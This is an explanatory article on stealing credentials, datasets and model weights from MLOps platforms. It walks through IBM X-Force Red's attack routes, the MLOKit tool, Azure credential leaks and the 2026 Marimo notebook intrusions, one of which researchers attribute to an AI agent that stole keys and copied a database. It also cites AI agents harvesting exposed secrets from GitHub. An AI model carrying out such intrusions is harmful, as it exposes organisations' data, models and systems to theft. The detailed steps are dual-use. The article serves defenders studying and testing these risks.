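# Theft of cloud credentials, datasets and model weights through compromised MLOps platforms

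## What an MLOps platform holds and how its parts connect

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of building, deploying and maintaining machine learning models through a repeatable and partly automatic process. It borrows from DevOps, the methods software teams use to test and release code quickly, and adds the data preparation, training, evaluation and monitoring that models need. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, dates the idea to 2015 and puts the market at $2.2 billion in 2024. An MLOps platform is the software used for this work. Some organisations run their own, often the open-source MLflow, while others rent one, such as Azure Machine Learning, Amazon SageMaker or Google Vertex AI, from a cloud provider.

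An MLOps platform needs access to most of what a machine learning team owns. It reads training data from the organisation's stores, starts machines in its cloud account, and saves and fetches finished models. Whoever controls the platform may therefore be able to reach cloud credentials, datasets and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. Patel and colleagues warn that because the platform connects all of these, a single misconfiguration can expose credentials and allow further damage.

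### One model from data to deployment

Hawkins and Thompson are members of IBM X-Force Red, a team that simulates attacks on clients' systems to test them. Their paper *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* divides a model's life into five phases: design (which includes collecting and cleaning the data), building, testing, deployment and management. A bank that wants a model to flag fraudulent card payments would go through all five, using each part of the platform along the way.

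The bank's payment records sit in a data lake, a large central store of raw and processed data. The platform reaches them through a datastore link, a saved connection that can reach everything in the outside storage it points to. In Azure Machine Learning, a team works in a "workspace", and Microsoft's *Identify Azure Machine Learning resources* states that the workspace itself contains no data. Its datastores are references to Azure storage services, and the connection details are stored in Azure Key Vault, a separate service for secrets. Every new workspace starts with four such links, all to a storage account that comes with it, and teams can add links to other storage accounts or to a data lake.

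A data scientist explores the records in a notebook, a web document that combines notes, results and code that can be run one block at a time. The notebook runs on a compute instance, a cloud machine that the platform manages. Notebooks tend to contain credentials because pasting a password into the code is the quickest way to call an outside service. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins notes that an intruder can find such credentials and the addresses of other servers in notebooks. Azure also keeps the notebook files on a file share in the workspace's storage account, so anyone who can read that share can read the notebooks without opening the platform.

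Once the code works, the scientist submits it as a training job, which the platform runs on machines it starts on demand. Many teams automate this step. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), by the software company JFrog, describes a pipeline that retrains a model each night if the dataset has changed, evaluates the result and deploys it if it passes. The machine that runs a job holds the training code, environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts) and sometimes the training data. According to Hawkins, the environment variables often include credentials for the tracking server or for data lakes.

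The tracking server records each run's settings, results, logs and output files. The files themselves, including model weights, go to the artifact store, which is usually a cloud storage bucket. The bank's team may train dozens of versions before one is worth using, and the store keeps the output of them all. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that deleting a run does not remove its files, which someone has to clear out with a separate clean-up tool. An attacker may therefore be able to steal a model that the team discarded a year ago.

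The version that performs best gets a name and a version number in the model registry, the catalogue from which models are deployed. A registry entry mostly points to records kept elsewhere. *Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025), a set of conference slides, shows that an entry in MLflow points to a run, while an entry in SageMaker or Azure Machine Learning points to a training job, and that the model files are the output of that run or job. A thief can use the registry to find out which of many files is the model that matters.

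Deployment puts the registered model behind an endpoint, an address where the bank's payment software sends a transaction and gets back a fraud score. The machine behind the endpoint has to load the weights to answer, so it holds a copy of them. It can also use its own identity to access other cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services*.

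### Records in one place, files in another

An MLOps platform lists its users' models, but the model files are mostly stored outside it. According to MLflow's *Architecture Overview*, the platform's database holds the records of experiments and runs, while model files, which are too large for it, go to cheap bulk storage such as Amazon S3. In the managed version of MLflow on SageMaker, according to AWS's *Accelerate generative AI development using managed MLflow on Amazon SageMaker AI*, the server and its database are in an account that AWS runs, and the weights are in a bucket in the customer's own account. The customer has to give MLflow access to that bucket explicitly.

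The platform and its storage bucket have separate permissions, and either can allow access that the other denies. By default, an MLflow server fetches files from the bucket with its own storage credentials and passes them to users. MLflow warns that this gives users the server's access to all the artifacts it can reach. Someone with no permissions on the bucket can therefore still download models from it.

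An administrator can stop the tracking server from passing files between users and storage, and then each user's software needs its own storage credentials. The web interface is an exception. According to MLflow, since version 3.15.0 it gets a short-lived download link from the tracking server when a file is stored directly on Amazon S3. A stolen login to the server can therefore still yield weights. A stolen bucket key also yields them, and its use leaves no trace on the tracking server. MLflow says that letting users reach storage directly may be poor practice for controlling access, though it spares the server from passing along large files.

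In Azure, a workspace reaches its default storage account with a shared key unless an administrator chooses otherwise. Microsoft says that anyone who has the key and access to the storage account can get the data. Under the alternative, identity-based access, data scientists need a role on the storage account as well as a role in the workspace. However, a training job can run under the identity of the machine instead of the person who submitted it. In that case, according to Microsoft, the machine needs permission on the storage. A user with no storage role may then be able to read the data by submitting a job.

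Working out who can take a model therefore means checking both who may log in to the platform and which people, machines and keys have access to the bucket.

### Keys, tokens and machine identities

A static key is a credential that stays valid until someone revokes it. Passwords, storage account keys and most API keys (strings that identify one program to another) are static keys. A copy in a forgotten notebook works as well as the original and usually works from anywhere.

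A short-lived token expires, typically within minutes or hours. The signed download links in recent versions of MLflow also expire. When a user downloads a file stored in S3, the browser receives a link that is valid for five minutes by default, and according to MLflow, anyone who holds the link can fetch the file until then. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a credential but doesn't check who is using it.

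Datastore links can be key-based or identity-based. If a link uses a stored key, Azure keeps the key in the workspace's vault, where other workspace users with sufficient permission can retrieve it. Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* describes this as a possible security concern. Microsoft includes the permission in the standard role for data scientists, so anyone with one scientist's login can obtain a storage key that still works after the scientist changes the password. An identity-based link stores no credential, and Azure checks the permissions of the account that requests the data.

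A machine identity is the cloud account that a server, notebook or training job uses, as distinct from a person's account. Azure calls these managed identities; on AWS, an administrator attaches a "role" to the machine. Some identities belong to a single resource and are deleted with it. Several resources can also share one identity, which is convenient, but code running on any of them can then use every permission the group needs.

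Software on the machine obtains credentials for this identity from the metadata service, an address inside the cloud machine that only programs running there can reach. AWS says its version supplies temporary credentials that change frequently, so developers don't have to write permanent keys into their code or copy them onto machines by hand. This leaves no permanent key in a file for someone to find, but an intruder's program can obtain the same credentials as the owner's. Microsoft warns that all code on an Azure virtual machine can obtain tokens for any managed identity available there. Although the tokens expire, the intruder's code can request new ones for as long as it keeps running. The identity's permissions limit the damage. On an Azure compute cluster, according to Microsoft, those permissions include fetching the connection details of datastores from the vault, so an intruder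 who can run code there may need few further steps to reach stored data.

### What a thief gains

Hawkins and Thompson give four motives for attacking these platforms. A thief who takes a model and its data avoids much of the expense of training. The data may include personal details or health records, as may the internal documents that a company lets a language model search. A thief can also extort the owner by threatening to publish private models and datasets. An attacker who wants to cause harm can corrupt a model so that the service built on it becomes unreliable.

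Hawkins adds that a criminal with a copy of the bank's fraud model could test payments on it in private until one passes, and that model files may also contain embedded passwords for other systems.

IBM's list omits the resale of access, in which an intruder sells other people the use of a model while the victim pays for the computing. The intruder needs only a working credential and does not have to take any files out of the organisation. The list is also based on professional testers' forecast of what attackers will want rather than a count of thefts, so it gives little indication of which motive is most common.

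### Three places to start from

The most familiar starting position for an intruder is a stolen user login, whether a password, an API key or a token copied from someone's computer. Hawkins and Thompson begin all their tests with a stolen login, and they name file shares, intranet pages, workstations and social engineering as common sources. The intruder gets the login owner's permissions, which may well cover models and data links if the owner is a data scientist.

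An intruder can also get code to run inside a notebook or a job without logging in to the platform. If the platform automatically pulls training scripts from a code repository, the intruder only needs to change a script there. A malicious model or dataset file can also work. JFrog found in 2024 that most model formats then in use could run code as soon as someone loaded the model, and that at least one popular library for loading datasets had the same problem. This code acts under the machine's identity and can read the machine's files and environment variables. It may have more or less access than the person who started the job.

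An attacker who exploits a flaw in the server itself needs neither a login nor a foothold in anyone's code. The flaw may be a programming error or the lack of any login. JFrog examined six popular open-source platforms and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities to the makers of machine learning software. In their default configurations at the time, three products (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow) let anyone who could reach them over the network run code on them. How much an intruder gains depends on the flaw. One that gives full control of an MLflow server in its default mode also gives access to the server's storage credentials and every model those credentials can open.

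An intruder can usually use one kind of access to gain another. With a stolen login that allows jobs, the intruder can submit one to run code under a machine identity. An intruder who can run code in a notebook may find the password to the tracking server.

After gaining access, an intruder can often continue using only the platform's normal functions. The platform is designed to let users list and download models, open datasets and start jobs, and each action has a button or a documented programming interface. JFrog likewise points out that pipelines are designed to run whatever code the user supplies. Hawkins and Thompson used valid credentials to take models and datasets from Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI through the ordinary interfaces.

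Software updates can fix a flaw in the server, but they don't stop an intruder from using a valid login. The theft is also hard to distinguish from normal work in the logs, and Hawkins and Thompson found in early 2025 that defenders had few public detection rules. Permissions hinder the intruder more directly. Microsoft advises, mainly because computing is expensive, that only administrators should create or change compute resources and that data scientists should only use them. Where an organisation follows that advice, an intruder with a scientist's login cannot set up a new machine with a more powerful identity, but can still run jobs on existing machines.

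## Testing what one stolen login can reach

In 2025 IBM X-Force Red published two studies of what an intruder can do on an MLOps platform with a stolen login. Hawkins and Thompson released the first in January, with attacks on Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and BigML, a hosted platform for building models. Hawkins presented the second at the TROOPERS security conference in June. It covers the model-training systems MLflow, SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. Together the studies describe seven routes to models, datasets or further credentials.

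| Platform | Starting access | What the intruder reaches | Minimum permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token, from phishing | Models in the workspace | The scientist's own access; IBM names no lower limit |
| BigML | An API key in a public code repository | Private datasets | The key's own access; IBM names no lower limit |
| Vertex AI | An engineer's access token, from a workstation | Models that the engineer can open | The engineer's own access; IBM names no lower limit |
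| MLflow | A password in an Azure Machine Learning notebook | Registered models | IBM names no lower limit; by default every MLflow user can read every model |
| SageMaker | AWS keys in a public code repository | Registered models | Read-only access to SageMaker and to S3 storage |
| SageMaker | AWS keys in a public code repository | A notebook machine and the credentials on it | Full access to SageMaker |
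| SageMaker | A code repository token on a file share | A training machine and the credentials on it | The token's own access, which included changing code |

IBM's online write-ups of these attacks give the exact minimum access needed only for the two that use AWS keys. For the others, they identify the person or key whose access the intruder had. That access was sufficient, but less might also have worked.

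### Three platforms, three kinds of login

The Azure attack begins with device code phishing. The intruder starts a sign-in on their own computer, which produces a code, and persuades a data scientist to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. The scientist also completes any second check, such as a phone prompt, so multi-factor authentication may not help. The intruder then receives an access token in the scientist's name and can copy any model the scientist can open. Organisations that don't need device code sign-in can block it.

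On BigML, an intruder only needs an API key left in a public GitHub repository to access an organisation's account and download its private datasets. The keys are static, so one published years ago may still work. Hawkins and Thompson recommend replacing keys often and using BigML's "alternative keys", which an administrator can restrict to particular resources so that a leaked key exposes fewer datasets.

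Academic researchers had already attacked BigML differently, by sending a model many questions and using the answers to build an imitation of it. Although both attacks are called "model extraction", the academic method needs only a paying customer's access but produces a reconstruction, while someone with a stolen key can download the original.

The Vertex AI route is much longer. An employee opens a phishing attachment, which installs a remote-control program. The intruder then gains higher privileges through Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on many company networks, and uses them to get into a machine learning engineer's workstation, where Google's command-line software has left access tokens. The intruder uses one of these tokens to export a model from Vertex AI to a storage bucket, then downloads the files. The stolen login must therefore have write access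 to a bucket, and the export is an extra event that a log can record. Hawkins and Thompson advise Vertex AI customers to turn on audit logs for data access.

Some of these starting points are harder to reach than others. An intruder with that much power in Active Directory can probably get into many of the company's systems, not just the MLOps platform. The BigML attack requires no break-in. In three of the seven attacks, the credentials came from public code, and an organisation can search its own public code for keys with little effort.

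### From a notebook to the model registry

One attack chain in the June study crosses from Azure Machine Learning to MLflow. It starts like the Vertex AI attack, with phishing, Active Directory and a workstation, this time a data scientist's. The intruder finds the scientist's Azure Machine Learning credentials there and logs in. A notebook in the workspace sends finished models to an MLflow tracking server and contains the scientist's MLflow user name and password in clear text. Hawkins used them to log in to the server, list the models in its registry and download all of one model's files.

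An administrator reviewing the scientist's permissions in Azure would have found nothing about MLflow, because the link between the two systems existed only as a line of text in a notebook. Access reviews usually cover one system at a time, so they can easily miss this kind of link.

The simplest way to break the chain is to keep the password out of the notebook. Hawkins recommends that notebooks fetch credentials from an encrypted file or a secret manager, a service that stores passwords and gives them to approved users. This protects against someone who can only read the notebook file, and it leaves a record of each request. It helps less if the intruder can run the notebook as the scientist, because the notebook can then fetch the password for the intruder too.

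How much the MLflow password opens depends on the server's settings. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* explains that the server has no login until an administrator turns one on. Every user then has read permission by default, for registered models as well as experiments, so one ordinary password is enough to read the whole registry. An administrator can change this default, but Vulners' *EUVD-2026-31210*, an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that in MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier any logged-in user could list the versions of every registered model, whatever permissions the user had.

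### Read-only access is enough to copy a model

In the SageMaker theft, the intruder finds AWS keys in an organisation's public account on GitLab, another code-sharing site. Hawkins says the keys need, at minimum, the permissions in two AWS managed policies, which are ready-made sets of permissions that AWS maintains. The first gives read-only access to SageMaker, so the intruder can list the registered models and find where their files are stored. The second gives read-only access to S3, which lets the intruder download those files.

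Read-only access prevents a user from deleting or altering anything, but it still allows copying, which only requires reading the file. Administrators tend to treat it as the safe choice, yet a contractor, a monitoring tool or a new member of staff with these two policies can copy every registered model whose files are in the account's ordinary buckets.

Data scientists normally have this kind of SageMaker access. AWS's *Permissions*, part of a guide to building a secure machine learning platform, includes a sample policy that lets them list and view all SageMaker resources, and suggests naming specific actions instead if an organisation wants to restrict this. The storage access is more damaging because the S3 policy that Hawkins names applies to every bucket in the account. Unless a bucket has its own rules or a separate encryption key, the login that can copy the models can also copy the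 raw data.

Someone with full access to SageMaker may be unable to open an S3 bucket that someone with two read-only policies can copy in full. According to AWS, the full-access policy does not grant unrestricted access to S3 and supports only buckets and objects with certain SageMaker labels. Policy names are therefore an unreliable guide to what a role can read, and the surest way to find out is to try to open a file.

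Full access also lets an intruder change the script that a notebook machine runs when it starts. The security researcher Or Azarzar described this attack in 2021 using the AWS web interface, and Hawkins later automated it. The intruder must stop and restart the notebook, which its owner may notice, but then has complete control of the machine and any credentials or training data on it. AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?* states that the roles SageMaker creates in the console for notebooks and jobs include full access by default. Code running in one scientist's notebook may therefore already have permission to take over a colleague's.

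The last SageMaker attack needs no AWS credentials. On a company file share, the intruder finds a token for Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service that stores code. The intruder uses the token to change a training project, which an automatic process later fetches and runs on a SageMaker machine. A list of who has access to AWS would not include this token. Hawkins advises giving such tokens an expiry date. Requiring a second person to approve each change before it runs would also have stopped the attack, provided the token could not bypass that requirement.

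To counter the theft with AWS keys, Hawkins suggests allowing access to the storage only from known network addresses. Keys from a public repository would then fail on a stranger's computer, but would still work for an intruder already inside the company's network.

Other researchers have demonstrated attacks that need even less access. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* shows that excessive storage permissions alone could let an intruder run code in notebooks. It also describes a flaw, since fixed, that let someone with the Reader role do the same. XM Cyber found two ways for an attacker with minimal permissions on Vertex AI to gain wider ones. Hawkins also showed that an intruder who can write to the storage can replace a model with an altered one that runs the intruder's code after deployment.

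### MLOKit and the case for publishing it

X-Force Red released an open-source program, MLOKit, with the January study. It uses the platforms' documented programming interfaces, so it can do only what the credential it is given allows. It checks whether the credential works, lists the projects, datasets and models the credential can open, and downloads the ones the user selects. For a registered model, it also finds the model's files in storage, so the user doesn't need to know how each platform links models to files. The first version supported three platforms. By June, according to Hawkins, it supported five and had nine functions, including some that alter notebooks and models.

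Hawkins and Thompson wrote that they wanted to raise awareness of how intruders can misuse MLOps platforms and to help defenders detect it. Hawkins later listed a lack of tools for simulating such attacks among the reasons for the second study. To test its alarms, a security team has to produce suspicious activity, which without a tool means writing a program for each platform.

MLOKit exploits no secret flaw. A competent programmer could write the same tool from the public documentation, and keeping it private would not have made a stolen key any less useful. It was also not the first of its kind. *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) describes DLflow, a tool from the security company Protect AI that retrieves files from remote MLflow servers. Hawkins and Thompson add that attackers are probably developing their own private toolkits, which would strengthen the case for a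 public one, but they give no examples.

MLOKit also saves thieves time. Many criminals know how to use a stolen AWS key but have never seen a model registry, and the tool lets them get from the key to the model files without learning how a registry works. They can use a new tool on the day it comes out, while a defender may first have to switch on logging, write a detection rule and find out which alerts are false. Hawkins and Thompson published detection guidance with the tool, but it helps only the organisations that act on it.

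Publishing the functions that check, list and download seems more justified to me than withholding them, because they speed up normal use of a valid login and give defenders something to test against. The functions that alter notebooks and models are harder to defend on those grounds. They give an intruder a ready-made way to run code on other people's machines, and a tester could check most alarms by making a harmless change by hand. Neither study gives figures on who has used the tool, so this is a judgement about likely effects.

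### How common the problem is

Both studies start with an intruder who already has a credential, and neither measures how often intruders obtain one. Hawkins writes that the team carried out the attacks in the June study during work for clients, so they were more than laboratory exercises. However, the study does not say how many clients there were or how often attacks failed. Companies that pay for a simulated attack may also differ from other companies, perhaps because they are more careful than average or already suspected a problem.

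IBM sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. That is more reason to question the prediction that attackers will treat MLOps platforms as prime targets than to question whether a route exists, which anyone with a test account can check.

Patel and colleagues cite the January study as evidence that Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI are vulnerable to adversaries with valid credentials. "Vulnerable" may be misleading, since the vendors have nothing to fix. If there is a weakness, it is that a login gives access to more than its owner needs, and this varies by customer.

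There are also too few public records of attacks to calculate a rate. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) used all 26 cases then available in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some of these are authorised tests rather than crimes. An organisation therefore has to examine its own platform to learn its exposure.

### An authorised test at an invented firm

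An invented firm can show how such a test works. It has 40 data scientists, one tracking server and three storage buckets, which hold 12 TB of raw data, 0.8 TB of training data and 2 TB of model files. The registry contains one language model with 7 billion weights (parameters) and 30 adapters, each a small set of extra weights that fine-tunes the model for one purpose. All 40 scientists share one role, which the firm set up when the team had five people so that nobody would have to wait for permissions.

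Before the test starts, the people responsible for the platform, the cloud account and the data sign a document that names the servers and buckets the tester may try to open, the permitted actions, the dates, and a person to call if something breaks. If the firm rents its platform, the provider's rules on testing also apply, because the firm cannot authorize tests of the parts that run in the provider's account. One manager in the security team should know the dates, but the analysts who handle alerts should not, because the firm wants to find out whether they would notice a real intruder.

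An administrator then uses the normal process for new staff to create an account for a fictitious forty-first data scientist, with the same role and group memberships as the other forty. An administrator's account with some permissions removed would be a poor substitute because it might keep old exceptions that no data scientist has.

Some tests copy the real files. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* describes an earlier exercise in which Microsoft's red team found and extracted the training data and model file of an Azure service, used them to prepare inputs that would mislead the model, and tried those inputs on the live service. This demonstrated what a thief could do with a stolen model. A firm that only wants to know whether someone could steal its model can test this without copying it.

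The firm uses marker files instead. An administrator puts a small file containing a unique random string into each bucket, and the tester proves access by reporting the string. The marker has to be in the same folder as real files and have the same permissions and encryption key. Otherwise the tester may be able to open the marker but not the real files, or the reverse. In the registry, the administrator adds a dummy model with random weights.

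The firm can test the notebook chain in the same way. The administrator creates a second test account on the tracking server and writes its password into a notebook that the forty-first scientist can open. If the tester finds a real password while looking for the planted one, they note its location, do not try it, and report it the same day so that its owner can replace it.

The tester then logs in as the forty-first scientist and tries to list and open each item named in the document. MLOKit can do some of this on the platforms it supports, and the ordinary web interface can do much of it. The tester also submits a small job that tries to open the same markers, because a job may be able to open more than the scientist can, and leaving jobs out can make the firm look safer than it is. The tester then tries again from a computer outside the company network to check whether any restriction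 on network addresses works.

For each attempt, the tester records the time, the account or machine identity, the item and the result. Being able to see that a file exists is a different result from being able to open it. The tester also records refused attempts, so that the firm can check next year whether any of them now succeed.

The firm then compares the times with its logs and alerts. If the logs don't show a download, the firm needs to switch on logging. If they show it but no alert followed, the firm needs a detection rule. Hawkins has published search queries for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker that it could adapt. If there was an alert but nobody read it, the problem is staffing, and a new rule would probably make it worse.

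Small markers will not set off an alarm for large downloads, so the firm needs a dummy file of realistic size to test that alarm. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, a common format, so a 14 GB file of random numbers would do. Hawkins recommends testing altered models only outside production, where a mistake cannot affect customers.

After the test, an administrator deletes the test accounts, the planted password, the dummy model and the markers. Deleting the forty-first account matters most, because it has all the access of a real scientist and no owner who would notice if someone else used it.

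### The firm's access map

The tester turns the list into an access map, a table of everything one login can reach and how. At the invented firm, the test account could open every marker.

| Asset | Amount | Route from one scientist's login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data bucket | 12 TB | Shared role, directly or through a job | Can read all files |
| Training data bucket | 0.8 TB | Shared role, directly or through a job | Can read all files |
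| Model file bucket | 2 TB | Shared role, directly or through a job; also through the tracking server | Can read all files, including those of discarded versions |
| Tracking server | Records of all training runs | Scientist's login | Can read all records |
| Model registry | 1 model of 7 billion parameters and 30 adapters | Scientist's login to the tracking server | Can list and download all 31; their files are part of the 2 TB |
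| All storage | 14.8 TB | One login | Can read everything |

The 14.8 TB total is useful for comparing the firm before and after a change, but it is a poor measure of what the firm could lose. Raw data makes up 81% of it. The 7-billion-parameter model, which may have cost more to produce than anything else in storage, takes up about 14 GB, or roughly a thousandth. Putting the raw data out of reach would cut the total to 2.8 TB but leave the model as easy to steal as before. The firm should therefore look at each row of the map as well as the total.

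The map also shows two routes to the model files. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes roles that an administrator can define for particular resources within a single workspace. If the firm used these roles to divide up the registry but did not change the shared storage role, a scientist could no longer download another team's adapter from the tracking server but could still take it from the bucket.

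Because every login reaches the same things, an intruder needs only one of the 40 and can target the least careful owner. If each login has a probability p of being stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^40. This is about 18% when p is 0.5% and about 55% when p is 2%. Real thefts are not independent, since one phishing campaign can catch several people at once, so for the same p the probability of at least one theft is somewhat lower than the formula gives. Both values of p are assumptions, and the IBM studies contain no figures to replace them. The firm's own records of phishing and leaked keys would be a better source.

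## Finding and removing credentials stored on the platform

The invented firm's access map shows what one scientist's login can open. Credentials left on the platform can give an intruder further access, as the MLflow password in a notebook did in one of Hawkins's attacks. Some open databases and servers unrelated to machine learning. To remove these credentials, a team has to search beyond notebooks, the most obvious place to find them.

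### Where credentials collect

A notebook file saves the output of each block of code along with the code. If a scientist prints a key to check it and then rewrites the line without running it again, the key remains in the saved output until someone clears it. Even then, if the team keeps its notebooks in a code repository, the older versions still contain the key. In Azure Machine Learning, any user of a workspace can open the other users' notebooks, according to Surana's *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro.

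Any code that runs in a training job, including a library the scientist installed without examining it, can read the credentials in the job's environment variables. Surana notes that malicious packages aimed at users of PyTorch, a machine learning library, collect credentials from files and environment variables. The variables disappear when the job ends, but the job definition or settings file that supplied them usually remains.

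The tracking server can collect passwords by accident. Training scripts often record all their settings so that someone can repeat the run, and if those settings include a database password, the server stores it too. On an MLflow server with default permissions, every user can read it. Logs can also contain passwords, since programs sometimes print their connection details when a connection fails. These records last as long as the team keeps its experiment history, which may be years.

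A saved datastore link may contain a storage key, a database login or a service account password. In Azure Machine Learning, a user with only the Reader role could once retrieve these credentials. NetSPI reports that Microsoft has fixed this, but that anyone with write permission on the workspace can still get them. Deleting the link does not revoke the key, which may also be in use elsewhere.

Configuration files on a server hold the credentials that its software needs to start. Anyone who can run code as that software can read these files, which survive restarts and end up in backups. Some contain keys that were never secret. LiteLLM is a gateway program that passes requests to several AI providers and stores a key for each. The security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News'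 *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways that included the theft of credentials.

Container images are the easiest place to overlook. An image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and teams build images for training jobs and endpoints. Images consist of layers, so a file deleted in a later layer remains in the earlier one, and anyone who can download the image can extract it. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) analysed 337,171 images from the public library Docker Hub and from 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5% of them, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets. The study covered all kinds of software, so the rate for machine learning images may be different. It also found 275,269 servers still using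 leaked private keys to prove their identity, which suggests that many owners did not know about the leak or did not act on it.

### Storage keys in Azure's own files

Careful scientists cannot prevent every leak, because the platform itself may write credentials to disk. In 2022 Surana examined an Azure Machine Learning compute instance and found the main key to the workspace's storage account in clear text. The machine used this key to connect to the shared file store each time it started. Both the start-up error log and the system's log of administrator actions recorded the connection command, including the key.

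Microsoft fixed both leaks. While studying the fixes, Surana found the same key in the settings files of two programs that Microsoft installs to manage the machine. Surana then found that the web server's access log recorded a user's access token when the user closed a terminal in the browser, because the token was part of the web address.

All these files were on the compute instance and not in the workspace's storage, which gave them little protection because the default user on the machine could act as its administrator. According to Microsoft's advisory, an attacker needed a login and permission to read the logs, but no elevated rights. The tokens lasted about 90 minutes on average. The storage key had no expiry date and gave access to every notebook, dataset and model in the storage account. Surana concluded that if an intruder controls one compute instance, the owner should treat the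 whole workspace as compromised.

Developers could also share the logs outside the company. Surana found a public GitHub discussion about an older Azure service in which someone asked for the logs from the same start-up folder. A developer who posted them to get help with an error could have published a storage key without noticing.

Surana reported the first leak on 23 August 2022, according to *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting software flaws. Microsoft fixed a second leak on 31 October and a third on 7 December, and assigned the findings CVE-2023-23382. It also told customers they had to take action themselves to resolve the flaw. Surana later found that the storage key was no longer in any file on the machine and that the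 user's token no longer reached it.

Trend Micro later found related problems. The second part of *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* describes CVE-2023-28312, a flaw that let an attacker see what a user was doing on a compute instance, which Microsoft also fixed. Trend Micro's *You Can't See Me* shows that although the storage key was no longer on the disk, the machine still obtained it over the network whenever it connected to the file share. Surana told TechTarget that Microsoft had made its fixes silently and that the researchers struggled to learn when and how. Customers who aren't told about a fix cannot easily tell how long a key was exposed, which is a good reason to replace the key after any such report.

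### The attacks on Marimo notebooks in 2026

*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs in the widely used Jupyter notebook software, notes that its developers originally designed it for one person working on one computer. Many organisations now run notebooks on servers that others can reach, which is partly why notebook servers are risky places for credentials.

Marimo is a smaller open-source alternative to Jupyter. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a critical flaw that gave anyone who connected to one part of the program full use of a terminal without a login. Version 0.23.0 fixes it. The security company Sysdig set up decoy notebooks containing fake credentials. Its *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. The attacker looked around and left, then returned about ten minutes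 after first connecting and took the fake AWS keys in a visit of less than three minutes.

Between 11 and 14 April, Sysdig recorded 662 further attack events from 11 addresses. After getting in, attackers most often read the environment variables (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-39987 update*). One attacker tried more than 15 ways to open a remote connection from the decoy, all of which failed, and then used a password from those variables to log in to a decoy database. Another took a password from a settings file and copied everything in a second data store. Once they had the credentials, neither attacker needed another software flaw.

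An intrusion on 10 May went further. The intruder took two cloud credentials from a Marimo notebook and used them to get an SSH key, which allows remote login to a server, from AWS Secrets Manager. The SSH key opened a bastion, a server that guards the entrance to a private network, and from there the intruder copied an internal database. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) gives these times:

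| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first connection |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins | 30 seconds |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen AWS key | 62 min 47 s |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the SSH key | 63 min 8 s |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the bastion | 66 min 46 s |
| 19:32:23 | Last recorded database query | 68 min 39 s |

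Clark says the attack took under an hour, but these times span almost 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause before the intruder started using the AWS key, and the last query came less than six minutes after that. An organisation that noticed the break-in at the notebook would have had about an hour to revoke the key, while one that first noticed the key being used would have had almost no time.

Clark concludes that an AI agent chose the steps as it went along. One sign was that the intruder tried to read a database table that does not exist in the application it seemed to expect. A person can be just as fast. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in September a human attacker went from a Marimo notebook to a bastion in eight seconds. That time excludes the roughly four hours the attacker had spent writing and testing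 the tools in earlier sessions, according to Mascellino's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026).

In its report on the May intrusion, Sysdig does not say whether the notebook belonged to a real company. Sysdig had used decoys in April, and the September attacker entered a container where Sysdig had planted a trap, so the May notebook may well have been a decoy. If it was, the attacker's speed is still real, but Sysdig chose the permissions that let the notebook's key fetch an SSH key. The case would then show what attackers do when they find such permissions, but not how often companies grant them.

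### Scan, then revoke

The clean-up starts with searching everywhere credentials might be stored. Secret scanners look for strings in a known format, such as an AWS key, or strings that look random. A scanner has to read current files, the saved output of notebooks, the history of code repositories and every layer of container images. It also needs access to the tracking server's records, which an ordinary scan of the company's code doesn't cover.

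Scanners miss passwords that look like ordinary words, and they miss credentials in places they were not configured to search. In the September attack, one of the stolen keys was in Redis, a data store that the notebook application used in the background. A team can test its scanner by putting a fake credential in each kind of place and checking which ones it finds. The scanner's report also needs protection, because a thief could use it to locate the keys it found.

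Attackers search for exposed credentials too. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes AI agents that searched GitHub for application secrets and then used them inside the organisations that owned the secrets. A team that finds a credential in public code should therefore assume that someone has already copied it.

When a scan finds a key, the team should revoke it before deleting it from the file. Deletion removes only one copy, and the key still works for anyone who has another. It may also erase the only record of where the key was and who could read it, which would make the remaining work harder.

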